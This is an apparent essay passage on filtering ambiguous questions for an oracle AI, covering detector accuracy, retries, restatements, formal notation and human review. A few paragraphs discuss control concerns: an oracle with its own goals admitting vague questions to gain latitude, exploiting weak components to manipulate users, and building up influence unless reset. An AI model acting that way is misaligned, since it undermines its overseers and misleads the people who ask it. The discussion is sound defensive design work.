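Suppose N questions arrive and a share b of them are ambiguous. The detector has recall r, so it misses a share 1 − r of the ambiguous questions, and Nb(1 − r) of them reach the oracle. Its specificity is s, so N(1 − b)s clear questions reach the oracle as well. The ambiguous share of the admitted questions is therefore

b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)s).

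For example, if a detector with 70% recall and 50% specificity filters 1,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, it admits 150 ambiguous questions and 250 clear ones. Filtering lowers the share of ambiguous questions from 50% to 37.5%, but it also rejects 250 clear questions.

A stricter detector, with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 20%, admits 25 ambiguous and 100 clear questions. One in five admitted questions is still ambiguous, and the detector rejects four out of five clear questions. At a specificity of 50%, the filter admits 250 clear questions, so it could admit only two or three ambiguous ones to bring their share down to 1%. That requires a recall of about 99.5%.

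The same result is simpler as odds. Among admitted questions, the odds of ambiguous to clear are

b / (1 − b) × (1 − r) / s.

The ratio (1 − r)/s describes the filter alone. In the first illustration it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so even odds become 0.6 to 1. A filter that rejects questions at random has a ratio of 1 and leaves the mix unchanged, however many questions it rejects.

The table shows the formula's results for both illustrations and for three detectors from earlier sections. ARCHIVE's recall and specificity are estimates based on its published F1 scores.

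| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Ambiguous share admitted, base rate 50% | Ambiguous share admitted, base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 70% | 50% | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| Strict illustration | 95% | 20% | 20.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, on AmbigQA | 80% | 38% | 34% | 5.4% |
| ARCHIVE, on factual questions | About 50% | About 93% | 35% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted, on conversations | 93% | 66% | 9% | 1.1% |

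GPT-4o and ARCHIVE would pass almost the same mix of questions to the oracle, although GPT-4o rejects 62% of the clear questions and ARCHIVE only about 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol does much better than either, but it was tested on questions whose ambiguity is often visible in the conversation.

Lowering the base rate of ambiguous questions from 50% to 10% cuts the ambiguous share by a factor of six or more in every row, a larger reduction than replacing the worst detector in the table with the best. Teaching askers to write careful questions may therefore help more than improving the detector. Nobody has measured the base rate for questions sent to an oracle, and AmbigQA's rate of about 50% comes from casual web searches.

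A detector can also get better at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones and still pass a slightly higher proportion of ambiguous questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, when Su and Cardie gave GPT-4o Wikipedia passages, it accepted far more of the clear questions but missed more of the ambiguous ones. If half of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, the filter would admit 509 instead of 289, and the ambiguous share of those admitted would rise from 34% to 37%.

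### Questions that the benchmarks leave out

These recall and specificity figures come from questions about settled facts, but people would want to ask an oracle about other things. To keep the labels in QuireQA stable, Lee and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time or depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?" *FOReCAst* (2025), a forecasting benchmark that draws on Metaculus, excludes ambiguous and subjectively resolved questions, so it can measure how well a model forecasts but not how well it spots a bad question.

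Some of the missing questions would be easy to catch, so the omission is less damaging than it looks. A missing date or the word "my" is a fault in the wording, and a rule requiring every question to state its period and name its subject would catch both. The rule would not have helped with the market on Zelensky's suit, which had a deadline and a named subject.

Bosse and colleagues come closest to testing such a filter on questions about the future. They argue that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one. They don't report recall or specificity for their automatic checkers, but their figures allow a rough estimate of recall. About 11% of the original questions survived, and experts judged 8% of a sample of these to be flawed, so about 0.9% of the original questions were flawed and survived. If half of the original questions were flawed, the checkers caught about 98% of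 them. If a fifth were flawed, they caught about 96%, and if only one in twenty was, about 83%.

Even the lowest of these estimates is better than most detectors' results on AmbigQA. But a language model had added precise criteria to every question before the checkers read it, so the remaining faults may have been easy to find. Also, if half of the original questions were flawed, the checkers kept only about one in five of the sound ones, although they rejected some of the others for being dull rather than unclear.

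A designer could avoid unrepresentative benchmarks by testing on the questions the system actually receives. *ECLAIR* (2025) is a component that detects ambiguity and asks clarifying questions in a business assistant from Adobe. Its developers consider synthetic datasets too narrow, so they built and evaluated it on real queries from the assistant's users.

### Which model should run the filter

A filter built on a weaker model than the oracle can miss readings that the oracle takes into account. Suppose the filter's model has learned only the cinema release date of the Harry Potter film, while the oracle has also learned the premiere date. The filter lets the question through, and the oracle, uncertain which date the scorer will use, answers with a compromise between them, 10 November. This happens because the oracle is more capable than the filter, so improving the oracle would make it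 more common. *What Is a Clarification?* compares small and large models and offers some support for this worry.

Giving the filter documents to consult should help with readings that someone has written about, although Su and Cardie's results with passages are not encouraging. Writing the scoring program before asking the question is more promising. The oracle's reward then depends on predicting the program's output, so only one reading counts and the oracle gains nothing by compromising between readings. The program may still not measure what the asker meant.

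*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar case in mathematics. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The problem was worded vaguely on the website that collects Erdős's problems, so it was unclear whether the proof settled the version he had intended. Participants in the site's forum then agreed on the intended version, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to it. People could notice the mismatch because a proof shows what it proves, whereas a date or a choice from a short list doesn't show the asker which version of the question was answered.

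Using the oracle as the filter would remove the gap in ability between filter and oracle. *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (2025) comes close to requiring this, because it defines a question as ambiguous if an oracle returns more than one answer to it. But the paper calls consulting the oracle impractical, since the oracle may not exist or may cost too much. With an oracle AI, a more basic objection is that the question would reach the oracle unchecked.

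An oracle that filters its own questions would also repeat its own mistakes. If it finds only one reading of an ambiguous question, it will admit the question and answer that reading, and its output won't reveal the problem. The agents Bosse and colleagues used to resolve questions show how strongly errors can overlap between copies of a model. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with a third copy, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which ran only on the 131 questions where the copies disagreed. Changing the prompt therefore adds some independence, and changing the model seems to add more, but the combined system still caught only one of the three failed questions in the expert's audit.

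There is also a safety reason to separate the filter from the oracle. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, warn that a larger AI system might exploit weaknesses in a specialised component to manipulate its user. If an oracle with its own goals also ran the filter, it could admit vague questions because they left it a choice of answers. This conjecture is untested, but the risk is easy to guard against. A sensible compromise is a filter built on a different model of similar ability, from a different developer if possible.

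### Askers who try again

Even an honest asker whose question is rejected will probably reword it and submit it again. If a detector with a recall of 70% gave an independent verdict each time, it would reject an ambiguous question three times in a row with a probability of 0.7³, or 34%, so 66% of ambiguous questions would get through within three tries. With a specificity of 50%, 87.5% of clear questions would also get through. Out of 1,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, the filter would admit about 329 ambiguous and 438 clear ones, so 43% of the admitted questions would be ambiguous, compared with 37.5% if each question had only one try. With unlimited tries, every question would eventually get through, so the filter would have no effect.

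An asker might be able to get an ambiguous question past the filter with trivial edits that don't make it any clearer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, built a detector on the observation that a model's answers can change when someone swaps a word for a synonym, replaces "Who's" with "Who is", or puts "Hey so" at the front. A filter's decisions might change just as easily.

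But rewording may also make an ambiguous question clear, which is the purpose of rejecting it. Suppose each rewording of an ambiguous question has a 50% chance of making it clear, and that clear questions stay clear. After three tries, 27% of the admitted questions are ambiguous, a smaller share than with a single try. Letting people try again lowers the ambiguous share as long as more than one in seven rewordings of ambiguous questions makes them clear.

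The filter can help more askers fix their rejected questions by listing the readings it found, so that they can pick one. It should also keep a record of rejected versions and compare each new version with them. Sarma and Hay mention a proposal to reset an oracle after every question, so that it can't build up influence over its users. The filter should not be reset with the oracle, because it would lose this record and treat every attempt as the first.

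### Rejecting when in doubt

A designer who cares more about protecting the oracle than about serving the askers could make the filter very strict, for example by admitting a question only if several detectors agree that it is clear. If the detectors were independent, each with 70% recall and 50% specificity, requiring nine to agree would cut the ambiguous share of admitted questions to 1%, but only about one question in every 1,000 would get in.

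Raising the threshold of a single detector similarly rejects many clear questions unless the detector's score separates them well from ambiguous ones. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the detectors of Chen and colleagues, which used open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.63. If the scores for ambiguous and clear questions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.63 that is strict enough to catch 95% of the ambiguous questions also rejects 88% of the clear ones, and 29% of the questions it admits are still ambiguous.

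Forecasting researchers reject many questions, and this suits their purposes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) collected over 500 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets and kept the 242 that passed verification. All the collected questions had already resolved, so many of the rejected ones must have been usable. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) cut its test set from 1,000 questions written by a language model to 302. One step removed the 15% that Grok 4.1 Fast, a model with access to web search, answered correctly fewer than three times in five attempts. Later steps included a manual check for questions with several possible answers.

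Researchers who need a few hundred good questions can discard the rest without losing anything important, but someone who needs the answer to one particular question can't replace it with another. The people running an oracle also can't use the search-based check, which works only once the answer is public. Lee and colleagues also warn that people could use ambiguity detectors to suppress legitimate requests.

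### Answering every reading

The filter could list an ambiguous question's readings and submit each one to the oracle separately, instead of rejecting the question. The oracle would earn one reward for the date of the Harry Potter premiere and another for the date of the cinema release, and 10 November would be a bad answer to both. The asker would read the answer to the question they meant. Making such a list is easier than guaranteeing that no reading is missing, because the list only has to include the reading the asker had in mind, which is more likely to be common than obscure.

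The best evidence on whether models can produce such lists comes from *What Is a Clarification?*, where even GPT-5.5 missed some of the readings that it could answer. The paper also has the model abstain if no answer is left on the list, answer if there is one, and ask if there are several. This rule led in most of the tests, ahead of prompts that told the model to choose. In a filter, the risky case is a list with one entry, because the question looks clear even if the model has missed other readings.

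The number of readings is a practical problem too. Su and Cardie's sample of AmbigQA has 2,460 readings for 575 ambiguous questions, about 4.3 each. Answering every reading weakens the restriction meant to make a low-bandwidth oracle safe. An answer chosen from a list of 16 carries at most 4 bits of information, but answers to four readings can carry up to 16 bits, or 65,536 combinations of answers. This gives the oracle much more room to influence its readers.

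### Confirming a restatement

The filter could also rewrite the question in precise terms and ask whether that is what the asker meant. However, Chen and colleagues point out that a language model has to interpret an ambiguous question before it can rephrase it, so its version tends to keep only one of the readings. Someone who types "When did the team win the championship?" might get back a clear question about the wrong team.

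Their experiments only partly support this argument. To avoid interpreting the question, their detectors make small mechanical edits to it instead of asking a model to paraphrase it. The edits reportedly gave better results than paraphrases. On conversational questions, the version with fixed editing rules reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 for four detectors that don't edit the question. On AmbigQA, the advantage almost disappears. Averaged over the three models, both of their detectors score 0.55, compared with 0.54 for two standard methods that only compare sampled answers.

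Askers can easily notice a restatement that names the wrong team, but not one that settles a detail they have never thought about. Nobody seems to have measured how often people approve a restatement that differs from what they meant. The closest evidence is the study by Zheng and colleagues, in which people noticed fewer errors on topics they had answered clarifying questions about. Confirming a restatement might make askers less alert in the same way. Showing two or three restatements side by side should be safer, because askers can see from the differences what they are choosing between. AmbiSQL's multiple-choice questions do this for databases.

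### Templates and formal notation

In a narrow field, experts can list the usual ambiguities in advance. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a program that writes analysis code for particle collisions. Physicists often refer to the "leading" object in a collision, the one with the most momentum, and the result depends on whether they pick it before or after discarding particles that fail a selection. The experts wrote down this ambiguity and one other, whether an object comes from the raw event or from the selected part of it. When a request matches one of these patterns, the program asks the user to choose among the possible meanings. It is designed to detect only ambiguities that would lead to different code, not every linguistic ambiguity. A stricter version, built on a template, also limits the categories of ambiguity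 and the types of output.

A template for forecasting questions put to an oracle could require fields for the event, threshold, source, deadline and default answer. It would catch every missing field, but people would still fill in fields with vague words.

Writing questions in formal notation goes further than filtering them. Sarma and Hay argued that question-answering systems for ordinary language were poor candidates for a rigorously analysable oracle, and proposed working instead on mathematical software that combines programs that calculate with programs that check proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements led by researchers at Google DeepMind, shows how questions for such an oracle could be written. Contributors write each statement in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. Each statement has exactly one meaning, and scoring needs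 no interpretation because the program either accepts a proof or rejects it. Questions that ask for a value, such as the smallest n with some property, have a separate place for the answer, which the solver must then prove correct.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement has a single meaning but not the intended one. Contributors have fixed 291 such errors. An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements found that at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four could not be proved as written, and three made a weaker claim than intended. Someone who gave an oracle one of those three statements could receive a correct proof of something less interesting than they wanted.

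Writing the formal version also exposes gaps in the original. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether infinitely many values of a polynomial f of degree k are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime raised to that power divides them. Several attempts to formalise it showed that it needed more conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two. Mathematicians often leave out such conditions because other mathematicians supply them without thinking.

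The project also regularly runs AI theorem provers that try to prove or disprove every statement in the collection. When they succeed, it is usually because the statement contains an error. The people running an oracle could do something similar by having a weaker system attempt each question first. A suspiciously easy solution would suggest that the question doesn't mean what its author thinks. This works only if answers can be checked immediately, so it suits mathematics and database queries but not questions about next year's events.

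### Human review

A person can consider what the asker is likely to want, which no formal check can do. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, the organisers found several candidate questions in some problems and chose the one that best captured the "spirit" of the problem, usually the hardest. This is reasonable for a benchmark, whose organisers can decide what to test. Reviewing somebody else's question requires asking its author, which was impossible in the forum discussion of Problem 728 because Erdős died in 1996.

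Human review is not reliable enough to be the final check either. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every statement in Formal Conjectures, but they missed the 14 mismatches in the audit. Reviewing ordinary questions requires at least two people who search separately, for the same reason that labelling them does.

Time limits how many questions people can review. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, an expert took 13 minutes on average to determine the outcome of a question after its deadline, even with help from AI. If looking for second readings took as long, reviewing 1,000 questions would take about 217 hours, or twice that with two reviewers. Automatic checks can reduce this work by removing obvious failures first. People would then read every question the filter would admit, not only the doubtful ones, because the dangerous questions are those the detector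 wrongly passed as clear.

### Where a filter already works

Detectors are very good at recognising visibly defective questions, such as "who sings this". ARCHIVE's first stage catches nearly all of them and adds almost nothing to the cost of processing each question.

People asking an oracle would seldom submit fragments, though. Fragments seem to be rare even in ORCAS, the collection of web searches that most of these examples come from. Simple rules flagged about 124,000 of its 10.4 million searches as possible fragments, and human checks confirmed about a quarter of those examined. That suggests roughly 0.3% of all the searches are fragments, although the rules probably missed some.

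The same lightweight approach can also catch faults that matter more for an oracle. A program can check that a question includes a deadline, a source and a default answer, and that its calculations have no unknown quantities. If a question fails one of these checks, its author can fix the specific omission in a minute, so a false alarm wastes little time. These checks would not catch ambiguities such as the Harry Potter film's two release dates.
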